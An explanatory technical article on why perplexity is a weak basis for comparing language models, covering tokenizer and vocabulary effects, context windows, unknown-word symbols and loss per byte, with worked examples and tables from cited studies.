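# Why perplexity is a weak basis for comparing language models: vocabulary size, likelihood bounds and generative perplexity

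## What perplexity measures and what a fair comparison requires

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 on a news article is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Researchers rank models by perplexity because it takes little computation, needs no human judges and works on any text. But perplexity also depends on how the model splits the text into tokens, how much of the text it processes at once and where the probabilities come from, so perplexities from different papers are often not comparable.

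A language model assigns probabilities to text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter, describes a speech recognizer choosing between "back soonish" and "bassoon dish". The two sound almost the same, but the first is far more probable in English, and the language model supplies that probability.

Current models read text as tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and the vocabulary is the set of possible tokens. "Raining" may be a single token under one tokenizer and two tokens, "rain" and "ing", under another. An autoregressive model predicts tokens one at a time in a fixed order, normally left to right. At each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the tokens so far, and those probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying together the probabilities of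 the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole sequence:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Scoring a text this way is also fast because the evaluator already has the text, so the model predicts the fifth token from the real first four rather than from its own guesses.

### Log loss and perplexity

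Raw probabilities make a poor score, because they shrink with every added token. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Language Models*, a section of an online textbook, points out, any model gives *War and Peace* a vastly smaller probability than *The Little Prince*. Evaluators therefore take the negative logarithm of the probability, which is the log loss. Log losses add where probabilities multiply, so a total divides neatly into an average per token. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

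$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their log losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The total is 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. In nats, the total is 5.55, or 1.39 per token, and the perplexity is again e^1.39 ≈ 4.

The 4 can be read as a number of equally likely choices, because a model that gave exactly 1/4 to each of the four tokens would get the same score. A model that is always certain and always right scores 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary scores the size of the vocabulary. A model that gives probability zero to a token that then occurs scores infinity. A very low probability for a token that occurs also raises the score sharply. If the third token had received 1/800 instead of 1/8, the perplexity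 of the whole text would have risen from 4 to 12.6.

The other reading is a code length. A compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so the four tokens above take about 8 bits. A model that predicts the text better lets the program produce a smaller file.

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how hard a speech recognition task was. A task was harder when more words could plausibly come next.

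### Why a lower figure means a closer fit

The case for ranking models by perplexity rests on a short identity. Let *P* be the distribution that real texts come from and *Q* the model's distribution. Three quantities matter:

- The entropy of the data, $H(P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[-\log P(X)]$, is the expected log loss of an ideal predictor that knows *P* exactly.
- The cross-entropy, $H(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[-\log Q(X)]$, is the expected log loss of the model on texts from *P*.
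- The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), $D(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log (P(X)/Q(X))]$, is the expected extra log loss from predicting with *Q* instead of *P*.

For any single text *x*,

$$-\log Q(x)=-\log P(x)+\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and averaging both sides over texts drawn from *P* gives

$$H(P,Q)=H(P)+D(P\|Q)$$

The KL divergence is never negative. Since ln *u* ≤ *u* − 1 for every positive *u*, the quantity −*D* = E[ln(*Q*/*P*)] is at most E[*Q*/*P*] − 1, which is at most zero because the model's probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The divergence is zero only when *Q* equals *P*. No model's expected log loss can therefore be lower than the entropy.

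For example, suppose a source emits A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, independently at each step. Its entropy is 0.81 bits per token, so the best possible perplexity is 1.75. A model that assigns each letter a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 1 bit and a perplexity of 2. A model that assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B overestimates A, but its cross-entropy is 0.94 bits and its perplexity is 1.92, so it is still closer to the source than the first model.

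A model's cross-entropy on a language cannot be lower than the language's entropy, so it gives an upper bound on that entropy even when the true value is unknown. In 1992, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used this method in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. They scored a balanced sample of English with a model that predicted each word from the previous two, and obtained an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character for printed English.

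Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, apply the identity to validation perplexity, which is a model's own perplexity on real text that was not in its training data. For texts of *L* tokens, the logarithm of validation perplexity is the cross-entropy divided by *L*. The entropy term depends on the texts and on how the tokenizer cuts them, and the model has no influence on it. Subtract one model's figure from another's and the entropy drops out:

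$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(Q_1)-\log \mathrm{PPL}(Q_2)=\frac{D(P\|Q_1)-D(P\|Q_2)}{L}$$

So the model with the lower perplexity is closer to the source of the text, as measured by KL divergence. Few evaluation scores have such a direct justification.

Even in a fair comparison, a perplexity gap between two models does not show how far either is from perfect, because nobody knows the entropy *H(P)* of real language. A test set is also only a sample. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) scored one model on 20 random subsamples of a web corpus at each of several sizes. The spread of the results shrank steadily as the samples grew. The researchers chose a target of a million tokens per source for their benchmark, Paloma.

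### The same text, unseen and prepared in the same way

The entropy cancels only if both models predict the same text, after the same preprocessing, in the same units. Neither model may have trained on that text, and each must supply exact probabilities. The text must be real, not a model's own output. Both models must also get the same amount of context, or the result will partly reflect that difference.

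Training on the test text breaks the comparison because a model that has memorized a passage gives it a high probability without predicting anything new. Other documents quote the test documents, so keeping only the test documents themselves out of the training set is not enough. Magnusson and colleagues therefore removed every training document that shared a paragraph of 13 or more words with their test data, except in code, where short lines repeat too often for the method to work. This removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of documents, depending on the corpus. Outsiders cannot run this check on a model if its developer keeps the training data private.

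Preprocessing changes the source *P*. The Penn Treebank, a classic test set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, replaces uncommon words with a single "unknown" symbol, which makes the text easier to predict. The effect can be enormous. In the Paloma experiments, the same model could have a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of papers from another. The first collection contained large amounts of LaTeX, the markup language in which scientists typeset papers, and the model was trained only on filtered web pages. The two figures would be badly misleading as measures of the model's scientific knowledge.

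### Context length and long documents

Many documents are longer than a model's context length, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The solution that takes the least compute is to cut a document into windows and score each one alone. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a context length of 2,048. The windows cover the predictions of tokens 1 to 2,048, 2,049 to 4,096 and 4,097 to 4,500. At the start of the third window, the model has to predict token 4,097 from one preceding token, even though 4,096 tokens come before it in the document.

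A sliding window avoids this. The evaluator moves the window forward by a step shorter than the window, called the stride, and scores only the new tokens, using the overlap as context. Raschka notes that each token must count once, however many windows it appears in. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large, with a context length of 1,024, scores 19.44 on the WikiText-2 test set with separate windows and 16.44 with a stride of 512, using the same tokenizer in both runs.

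The choice also distorts comparisons between models, because a model with short windows has more tokens near the start of one. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, call this the "early token curse". They trained one design on Wikipedia articles at several window lengths and scored each version both ways:

| Window length (tokens) | Perplexity, separate windows | Perplexity, sliding by one token |
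|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 1,536 | 19.05 | 18.14 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

The longest version leads the 128-token version by 5.16 points when scored with separate windows but by only 1.84 with a sliding window, so most of the apparent benefit of long windows came from the scoring. The 1,024-token and 1,536-token versions also swap ranks, but the differences are too small to mean much, since the standard deviation for the 3,072-token model was 0.24.

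Sliding the window one token at a time is slow, but Press and colleagues found that a stride of 512 produced the same perplexity for their longest-context model and was 500 times faster. Biderman and colleagues still use separate windows by default in their widely used evaluation software to save computation, and they note that the problem shrinks as context lengths grow.

Both procedures yield proper probabilities, so the identity holds for both. The resulting ranking is of the model together with the scoring procedure, and with separate windows the KL divergence includes a penalty for ignoring earlier text. A longer context is a fair advantage when choosing a system to predict whole books, but the context has to be equal when judging which of two designs makes better use of the same information.

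Document boundaries matter for the same reason. Some evaluators join test documents together to fill each context window, which lets the model pick up hints from other documents on the same subject. Paloma scores each document alone. Short documents then get higher perplexities regardless of their content. For example, short posts from the social network Gab received higher perplexities than long discussion threads from 4chan, largely because the threads provided more context.

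Evaluation protocols still vary. *Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on extending context length, scores the 1,024 tokens that follow a context of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in each of 100 books. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) scores full documents, using a rolling evaluation for those longer than 2,048 tokens. Each protocol suits its purpose, but their perplexities are not comparable.

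### Where the conditions fail

An evaluator can meet all the conditions on text and context by running both models with the same script on the same fresh text. Three other conditions are harder to meet because they depend on the design of the models or the metric.

Perplexity is calculated from the average log loss per token, so models with different tokenizers divide their total loss on the same text by different numbers of tokens. Even a single model's score can be compared with figures in another unit. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* argues that the Hugging Face calculation averages over GPT-2's tokens, when results on WikiText-2 should be per word. The usual fix is to divide the total log loss by the number of bytes instead.

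Exact probabilities are not available for some kinds of model. A masked diffusion model starts from a fully masked sequence and fills in positions over several steps, in varying order. Many paths therefore lead to the same text, and summing their probabilities is not feasible. Developers instead report a bound on the log loss, and the gap between the bound and the true value can vary between models.

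Generative perplexity uses a second, fixed model to score text written by the model under test, so the calculation no longer includes real text. The entropy in the identity is now that of the tested model, so it no longer cancels when models are compared, and a model can lower its score by writing less varied text.

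## How vocabulary size changes perplexity per token

On the same text, a model with a larger vocabulary usually has a higher perplexity per token. In trained models, this is mainly because a larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020) give a different reason in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, where they write that a larger vocabulary "artificially increases perplexity" because the model "automatically has more words to choose from". Magnusson and colleagues give the same reason in their guidelines for Paloma. This common explanation, that the model has to spread its probability over more options, is exactly right for a model that has learned nothing but mostly wrong for a trained one.

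### Spreading probability over more options

A uniform predictor gives every token in a vocabulary of size *V* the same probability, so its loss is log *V* per token and its perplexity is exactly *V*, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) derive in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*. Ueberla (1994) gives a small example in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*. A language has four symbols, a, b, c and d, and a model with no information about the language gives each a probability of 1/4. The model's perplexity on the text "bddad" is 4, although three of the five symbols are d. With eight possible symbols, the perplexity on the same text would be 8, even if the extra four never occurred.

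Now take a trained model, Model A, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It cuts a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and has a total log loss of 800 bits on it. That is 3.2 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 9.2. Suppose the developer adds another 50,000 tokens that never occur, and the tokenizer still cuts the text in the same way. A uniform predictor's perplexity would double, from 50,000 to 100,000. But Model A can learn to give the new tokens almost no probability. Let ε be the probability they receive in total at each position, and let all the other probabilities shrink in proportion. Each token that does occur now has (1 − ε) times its old probability, so

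$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{new}}=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{old}}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the new tokens take 1% of the probability, which is a lot for tokens that never occur, the perplexity rises from 9.2 to 9.3. If they take 0.1%, it rises by less than 0.01. The number of added tokens does not appear in the formula. Training also lowers ε, because any probability on unused tokens raises the loss on the tokens that do occur.

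### Fewer tokens, each carrying more

Real vocabularies grow by adding tokens that occur in text. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase et al., 2025) describes the standard method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes as its vocabulary. BPE counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. Merging "t" and "he", for example, makes "the" one token wherever it used to be two. Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary and reduces the number of tokens in the sample.

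Merging two tokens into one raises perplexity per token, even though the text is no harder to predict. Suppose a model gives "rain" a probability of 1/8, and then gives "ing" a probability of 1/2. The log loss is 3 bits for the first token and 1 bit for the second, an average of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. If "raining" is a single token, an equally good model gives it a probability of 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. The log loss for the word is still 4 bits, but over one token instead of two, so the perplexity is 16.

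The new option does take probability away from "rain". Half of the old 1/8 belonged to "raining", so "rain" on its own now has a probability of 1/16 and a loss of 4 bits instead of 3. But the loss on the token after "rain" falls by exactly 1 bit, because the model no longer assigns probability to "ing" there. The phrase "rain today" therefore has the same total loss over the same two tokens, and the same perplexity.

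*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' perplexities word by word to detect false statements. The end of a word is usually easy to predict from its beginning, so averaging over a word's tokens would favour models that split words into more tokens. The paper therefore uses the highest value within each word instead.

The same thing happens over a whole text. Model B has a larger vocabulary than Model A and splits the 1,000-byte text into 200 tokens. The last row of the table shows Model B after an improvement that saves 20 bits.

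| Model | Total log loss (bits) | Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 250 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| B | 800 | 200 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| B, improved | 780 | 200 | 3.9 | 14.9 |

Models A and B predict the text equally well at first, and a compression program could use either to store it in about 100 bytes. Yet Model B's perplexity is 74% higher. Even the improved Model B, which predicts the text better than Model A, has a much higher perplexity. Model B's total loss would have to fall to 640 bits, a fifth less than Model A's, for the two perplexities to match.

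### Converting between token counts

The distortion is easy to undo when the token counts are available. A model with perplexity PPL on a text of *N* tokens has a total log loss of *L* = *N* log₂ PPL bits, so PPL raised to the power *N* equals 2 to the power *L*. If two models have the same total loss on the same text, then

$$\mathrm{PPL}_A^{\,N_A}=\mathrm{PPL}_B^{\,N_B}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathrm{PPL}_B=\mathrm{PPL}_A^{\,N_A/N_B}$$

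In the example, the exponent is 250/200 = 1.25, and 9.19 to the power 1.25 is 16. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) gives a formula that multiplies the logarithm of the perplexity by the number of tokens per character. Setting that product equal for two models gives the same rule.

This conversion also works when the losses differ. Raising the improved Model B's perplexity of 14.93 to the power 200/250 gives 8.7, the perplexity it would have if its 780 bits were divided among 250 tokens. This is lower than Model A's 9.2, so the ranking is now correct.

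No fixed multiplier can correct for a difference in tokenizers, because the token ratio is an exponent. With a ratio of 1.25, a perplexity of 3 corresponds to 3.9, but a perplexity of 100 corresponds to 316. The ratio also has to come from the test text. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that current tokenizers' token counts vary significantly between models and between domains, so a ratio from news articles may be wrong for computer code.

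Models with different tokenizers can still be compared. In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, Mielke recommends comparing total bits, which the conversion above does in different units. She recalls a paper that claimed it could not compare its results with previous work because the segmentation differed, and she answers, "yes, you can compare perplexities, no, not like that".

### One design with many vocabularies

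Hutchins and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, measured the effect in real models. They trained the same design repeatedly and changed only the vocabulary, then tested each version on the same collection of books. Multiplying the token count by the bits per token gives the total loss, and raising 2 to the bits per token gives the perplexity. These are the results for six vocabularies that the researchers built with the same software from the same training books:

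| Vocabulary size | Tokens (millions) | Bits per token | Total log loss (million bits) | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.1 | 2.125 | 38.5 | 4.4 |
| 1k | 15.9 | 2.477 | 39.3 | 5.6 |
| 4k | 12.6 | 3.021 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| 8k | 11.6 | 3.289 | 38.0 | 9.8 |
| 32k | 10.2 | 3.647 | 37.3 | 12.5 |
| 128k | 9.6 | 3.830 | 36.9 | 14.2 |

The smallest vocabulary has the best perplexity and the largest has the worst. Ranking by total loss almost reverses the order, with the 512 and 1k vocabularies as the only exception. Total loss falls by 4% from the first row to the last, while perplexity more than triples.

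The probability-spread explanation fits these figures poorly. The largest vocabulary is about 250 times the size of the smallest, so a uniform predictor's perplexity would also rise about 250-fold. Converting by token count comes much closer. If the total loss had stayed the same, it would give a perplexity of 16.0 for the largest vocabulary. The actual figure is 14.2 because that model also predicted the books better.

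Factors other than how the tokenizer cuts the text also contributed to the better prediction. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a larger vocabulary adds parameters to the model. They also fixed the context length and the training batches in tokens, so models with longer tokens had more of a book in context and processed more text during training. The totals rank the models fairly as trained, but they do not isolate the benefit of a larger vocabulary.

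The effect on perplexity also levels off. Quadrupling the vocabulary from 32k to 128k removed only 6% of the tokens and raised the perplexity by 14%. Liu and colleagues explain that standard BPE reaches a limit because it does not merge across spaces, so no token can be longer than a word. In their English test data, the average token covered 4.45 bytes with a vocabulary of 200,000. If every word in the data had its own token, the average would be only 4.68.

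### Why equal vocabulary sizes are not enough

If vocabulary size were the cause, two models with vocabularies of the same size would have comparable perplexities. Hutchins and colleagues also trained their design with four different vocabularies of 32k tokens each:

| 32k vocabulary | Tokens (millions) | Total log loss (million bits) | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 12.1 | 37.6 | 8.7 |
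| SubwordTextEncoder, from the training books | 11.1 | 37.2 | 10.2 |
| T5 | 10.5 | 37.1 | 11.5 |
| SentencePiece, from the training books | 10.2 | 37.3 | 12.5 |

The total losses are within 1.5% of each other, but the highest perplexity is 44% above the lowest. The model with the lowest perplexity has the highest total loss. The T5 row needs some caution because its tokenizer discards some of the spacing in the text, leaving the model slightly less to predict.

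Vocabularies of equal size can differ this much because some contain more tokens that are useful for the text being evaluated. Many of the tokens in a multilingual vocabulary, for example, are for languages other than English. Hutchins and colleagues note that such a vocabulary behaves much like a smaller one on English text.

SuperBPE, a tokenizer by Liu and colleagues, produces a larger gap. It first learns ordinary word pieces and then allows merges across spaces, so a common phrase such as "by the way" can become one token. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." has 13 tokens under standard BPE and 7 under SuperBPE. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one with each tokenizer. Both had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and the same training compute and context length in bytes. The average token covered 4.46 bytes under BPE and 6.09 under SuperBPE.

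The two models predicted text almost equally well, with losses of 0.7465 bits per byte for BPE and 0.7482 for SuperBPE. Multiplying by the bytes per token gives 3.33 and 4.56 bits per token, or perplexities of about 10 and 23.5. If SuperBPE had matched BPE's loss per byte, its perplexity would still have been 23.4, so nearly the whole gap comes from the difference in bytes per token.

Many of the extra tokens under BPE are very easy to predict. The three most common, "the", "of" and "to", occurred about ten times as often under BPE as under SuperBPE, because SuperBPE had merged most of them into longer tokens. Each easy token adds little to the total loss but adds one to the token count that the loss is divided by.

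A model with a smaller vocabulary can even have a higher perplexity per token. One version of SuperBPE reached 5.55 bytes per token with a vocabulary of 50,000, compared with 4.45 for standard BPE with 200,000. If two models used these tokenizers and both had a loss of 0.75 bits per byte, the one with the smaller vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 18, and the other about 10.

Perplexities per token are therefore directly comparable only when the models share a tokenizer. Magnusson and colleagues recommend a shared tokenizer for new experiments on Paloma and trained all six of their baseline models with the GPT-NeoX-20B vocabulary. Nobody can impose a tokenizer on a model after training, so for existing models they divide the total loss by the number of bytes.

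### Unknown words

Older language models predicted whole words from a fixed list and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" symbol. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell et al., 2018) calls the choice of list "something of a black art". Some researchers kept the most common words, such as the top 10,000, and others kept every word that appeared at least twice in the training text.

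The unknown symbol makes prediction easier because the model only has to predict that some rare word comes next, not which one. The symbol's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the words it stands for, so it is at least as high as that of any one of them. Replacing more words can therefore lower the perplexity while making the model less useful, as Cotterell and colleagues warn. A model with an empty word list would represent every text as a string of unknown symbols and have a perfect perplexity of 1.

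A rare word can add little to perplexity if the model treats it as an unknown symbol. Ueberla's speech-recognition model gave this symbol a constant probability of about 0.093, which he estimated from a training text of 50,000 words. Every unknown word, however obscure, therefore added 3.4 bits of loss, the same as a choice among 11 equally likely words.

Suppose that the 200 tokens of the original Model B are whole words, and that ten of them are rare words with a loss of 12 bits each, or 120 of the 800 bits. If the unknown symbol replaces those ten words, with a loss of 4 bits each time, the total falls to 720 bits and the perplexity falls from 16 to 12.1. The number of tokens has not changed. The loss is lower because the model no longer predicts the whole text, so converting between token counts cannot make the comparison fair. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages*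 (2015), a thesis, states that a fair comparison requires both models to cover the same vocabulary.

One repair is to charge the model for the words it did not identify. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for evaluating text generation, divides the probability of the unknown symbol evenly among the rare words:

$$P(w)=\frac{P(\text{unknown})}{|R|}\quad\text{for each rare word } w \text{ in the set } R$$

*On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019), a thesis that compares image-caption models, applies the same correction. If a test corpus has 1,000 different words and 400 of them are in the model's vocabulary, each of the other 600 receives 1/600 of the unknown-word symbol's probability. In the Model B example, a set of 256 rare words would add log₂ 256 = 8 bits to each of the ten unknown words, which would bring each back to 12 bits and the perplexity back to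 16. A set of 1,024 rare words would add 10 bits to each, and the perplexity would be 17.1. Because the result depends on the number of rare words, every model in a comparison has to use the same list of them.

The small vocabulary has an advantage here because the unknown symbol replaces the words that are hardest to predict. The 2019 thesis attributes the unfairness to this symbol, but its claim that smaller vocabularies have an advantage "regardless of what probabilities they actually output" cannot be literally true, because perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that occur.

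Tokenizers that start from single bytes can represent any text, so they need no unknown symbol. The problem survives in older datasets such as the Penn Treebank, and Hao and colleagues encountered it when they tested whether models with lower perplexity are better at predicting how long people look at each word. They used British newspaper editorials that ten people had read while a device tracked their eyes. They also measured how closely each model's predictions matched those of people who had tried to guess the next word. The table compares models of the same design trained on two different corpora:

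| Model | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Match with human guesses, Penn Treebank | Match with human guesses, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 205.7 | 358.6 | 0.331 | 0.455 |
| LSTM-425 | 118.4 | 224.4 | 0.271 | 0.437 |
| Transformer-424 | 144.1 | 329.4 | 0.274 | 0.462 |

The Penn Treebank models had far lower perplexities, but their predictions matched the human guesses less well, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting reading times. Differences in token counts cannot explain the lower perplexities, because Hao and colleagues calculated every perplexity over the same 60,916 tokens. They suggest two likely reasons: the Penn Treebank has the smallest vocabulary, and its text comes from newspapers, like the test text. The experiment does not separate the two. Vocabulary size alone is not a sufficient explanation, since GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens,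 had the lowest perplexity, at 87.6. Hao and colleagues therefore compared perplexities only between models trained on the same corpus.

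## Measuring loss per byte, character or word

Perplexity per token divides the total log loss by a count that depends on the tokenizer. The standard repair is to divide by a count that depends only on the text. Let *L* be a model's total log loss on a text, in bits, and let the text have *B* bytes, *C* characters and *W* words. Then

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{B}\qquad\text{bits per character}=\frac{L}{C}\qquad\text{word-level perplexity}=2^{L/W}$$

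A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. Changing the tokenizer leaves *B*, *C* and *W* the same, though it can change *L* because the model may predict the text better or worse.

Schaeffer and Koyejo write bits per byte as a product. If the tokenizer cuts the text into *N* tokens,

$$\frac{L}{B}=\frac{N}{B}\times\frac{L}{N}$$

The first factor is tokens per byte and the second is bits per token. Perplexity per token reflects only the second.

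In the 1,000-byte example, Model A has 0.25 tokens per byte and 3.2 bits per token, which makes 0.80 bits per byte. The improved Model B has 0.20 tokens per byte and 3.9 bits per token, which makes 0.78. Model B now comes out ahead, as it should. If the text has 160 words, word-level perplexity gives the same order:

| Score | Model A | Model B, improved |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 9.2 | 14.9 |
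| Bits per byte | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Word-level perplexity | 32.0 | 29.3 |

The 20 bits that Model B saves lower its bits per byte by 2.5% but its word-level perplexity by 8%, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss per word. Equal percentage gaps on the two scales therefore don't mean the same thing.

In *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, Hutchins and colleagues convert loss per token to perplexity per word. Their largest model had a loss of 3.22 bits per token on a test set of old books with 10,229,476 tokens and 6,966,499 words. That is 1.468 tokens per word, so the loss is 4.73 bits per word and the perplexity is 26.5 per word, compared with 9.3 per token. The conversion let them compare their model, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with the earlier Routing Transformer, which had 98,000 and a perplexity of 33.2 per word. Such conversions should start from unrounded figures,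 because rounding the loss to 3.22 already leaves the word-level perplexity uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction.

Bits per byte is now the usual way to compare models with different tokenizers. The Pile, a large collection of training text from 2020, uses it, and Magnusson and colleagues follow that example in Paloma. Many papers describe the measure as independent of the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute this.

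### What the total has to cover

The conversion is fair only if *L* covers the same complete text for both models. This requires lossless tokenization, meaning that the exact original text can be rebuilt from the tokens. If a tokenizer lowercases the text or, like T5's, drops some of the spacing, the byte count still includes the missing material, so the model gets credit for text it never predicted.

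Unknown-word symbols cause a larger loss of the same kind. Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, studied languages that can express a whole sentence in one word. Their Central Alaskan Yup'ik New Testament has 108,757 words, of which 30,980 are distinct, while the English one has 210,395 words, of which 5,067 are distinct. A fixed word list would miss far more of the Yup'ik text, so the researchers used tokenizers that rarely produce unknown symbols and compared them by perplexity per character, 2 to the power *L*/*C*. A tokenizer based on linguistic analysis of word structure performed best in the languages that had one.

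Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* that leaving unknown words out of the calculation favours the model with more of them. Removing the same words from the other model's total would be unfair to a model that can predict them. The paper compares word-list models with models that use smaller tokens by the share of words each predicts correctly. It uses word-level perplexity only between models that can represent any word.

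The evaluator also has to treat the ends of texts the same way for both models. Many models predict a special symbol at the end of each text, and the log loss on that symbol measures how well the model predicted that the text would stop there. Without the symbol, the score measures the probability that a text begins with the given words, not that it consists of exactly those words. Either convention works if it is applied to both models. If the 1,000 bytes in the example are twenty short posts, and the evaluator counts the end symbols only for Model B, those symbols add 40 bits at 2 bits each. This raises Model B from 0.78 to 0.82 bits per byte, which is worse than Model A's score.

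The start of a text needs the same care. Magnusson and colleagues place a special symbol before each document so the model can predict the first token from it. Some evaluation scripts have no such symbol and skip the first token instead. That token could be a whole phrase such as "By the way" under a tokenizer with long tokens, but might be just "By" under another, so the two loss totals would cover different amounts of text.

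### Writing systems and word boundaries

Loss per byte and loss per character rank two models the same way on a given text, because converting from one to the other multiplies both models' losses by the same number. The choice matters when a comparison involves several languages.

Nearly all modern text uses the UTF-8 encoding, in which each character takes one to four bytes. Unaccented Latin letters, digits and spaces take one byte. Most Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Arabic and accented Latin letters take two. Hindi letters and most Chinese characters take three, and most emoji take four. Bits per character equals bits per byte multiplied by the average number of bytes per character, which is close to 1 for English and close to 3 for Chinese.

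*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports almost identical losses for one multilingual model on Spanish and Urdu, at 0.881 and 0.879 bits per character. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, and if its letters take two bytes and its spaces one, its loss is only about half a bit per byte, while the Spanish figure hardly changes. Neither loss per character nor loss per byte shows which language the model handles better, because a character in one script can carry more information than one in another.

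Averaging across languages can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two models predict an English text and a Hindi text of 1,000 characters each, and that for simplicity every Hindi character takes three bytes:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss, English (bits) | 800 | 900 |
| Total log loss, Hindi (bits) | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Average of the two bits-per-character scores | 1.15 | 1.125 |
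| Average of the two bits-per-byte scores | 0.65 | 0.675 |

Model Y scores better per character and Model X scores better per byte, because dividing the Hindi losses by 3,000 bytes instead of 1,000 characters shrinks Model Y's advantage in Hindi. Adding the losses across languages before dividing avoids the conflict. Model Y's total is 2,250 bits and Model X's is 2,300, so Model Y has the lower loss in either unit, but the language with more text, or with more bits per text, then has more influence on the result.

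Words are the least stable unit across languages. In St. Lawrence Island Yupik, for example, "she is a woman" is a single word, "aghnaaguq". Schwartz and colleagues used word-level perplexity to compare how difficult different languages are for a model, but this partly measures how much meaning each word carries. Their English New Testament has 1.93 times as many words as the Central Alaskan Yup'ik one. If a model had the same total loss on both and a word-level perplexity of 64 on the English, its word-level perplexity on the Yup'ik would be about 3,100. Comparing total losses avoids this distortion when the texts are translations of each other.

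Even within one language, evaluators have to agree on what a word is. Some count everything between two spaces as one word, while others count punctuation marks separately. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words. Counting bytes requires no such agreement, which is a good reason to prefer loss per byte.

### One string, many token sequences

So far, *L* has been the log loss of the one token sequence that the tokenizer produces. But a vocabulary usually allows many sequences for the same string. Chirkova and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can then be a single token, "c" followed by "ab", "ca" followed by "b", or three separate letters. The number of sequences can double with each extra letter, so a ten-letter word can have up to 512.

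A language model gives some probability to each of these sequences. The probability of the string itself is the sum over all of them:

$$P(S)=\sum_{T\to S}P(T)$$

where the sum runs over every token sequence *T* that spells out the string *S*. The usual score keeps only one term, the tokenizer's own sequence *T*\*. Since the other terms cannot be negative, this gives a lower bound on the string's probability and an upper bound on its log loss.

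Suppose a model gives the string "ab" a probability of 0.30 as one token and 0.02 as two. The tokenizer produces the single token, so the usual score is −log₂ 0.30 = 1.74 bits. The true probability is 0.32, which costs only 1.64 bits. The difference of 0.09 bits is the slack, the distance between the bound and the true value. In general,

$$\text{slack}=-\log_2\frac{P(T^*)}{P(S)}$$

so the slack depends only on what share of the string's probability belongs to the tokenizer's own sequence. Here that share is 0.30/0.32, or about 94%. If the share were 99.9% for each word in a text of 1,000 words, independently of the others, the total slack would be about 1.4 bits. At 5 bits per word, the total loss would be 5,000 bits, so the slack would be negligible.

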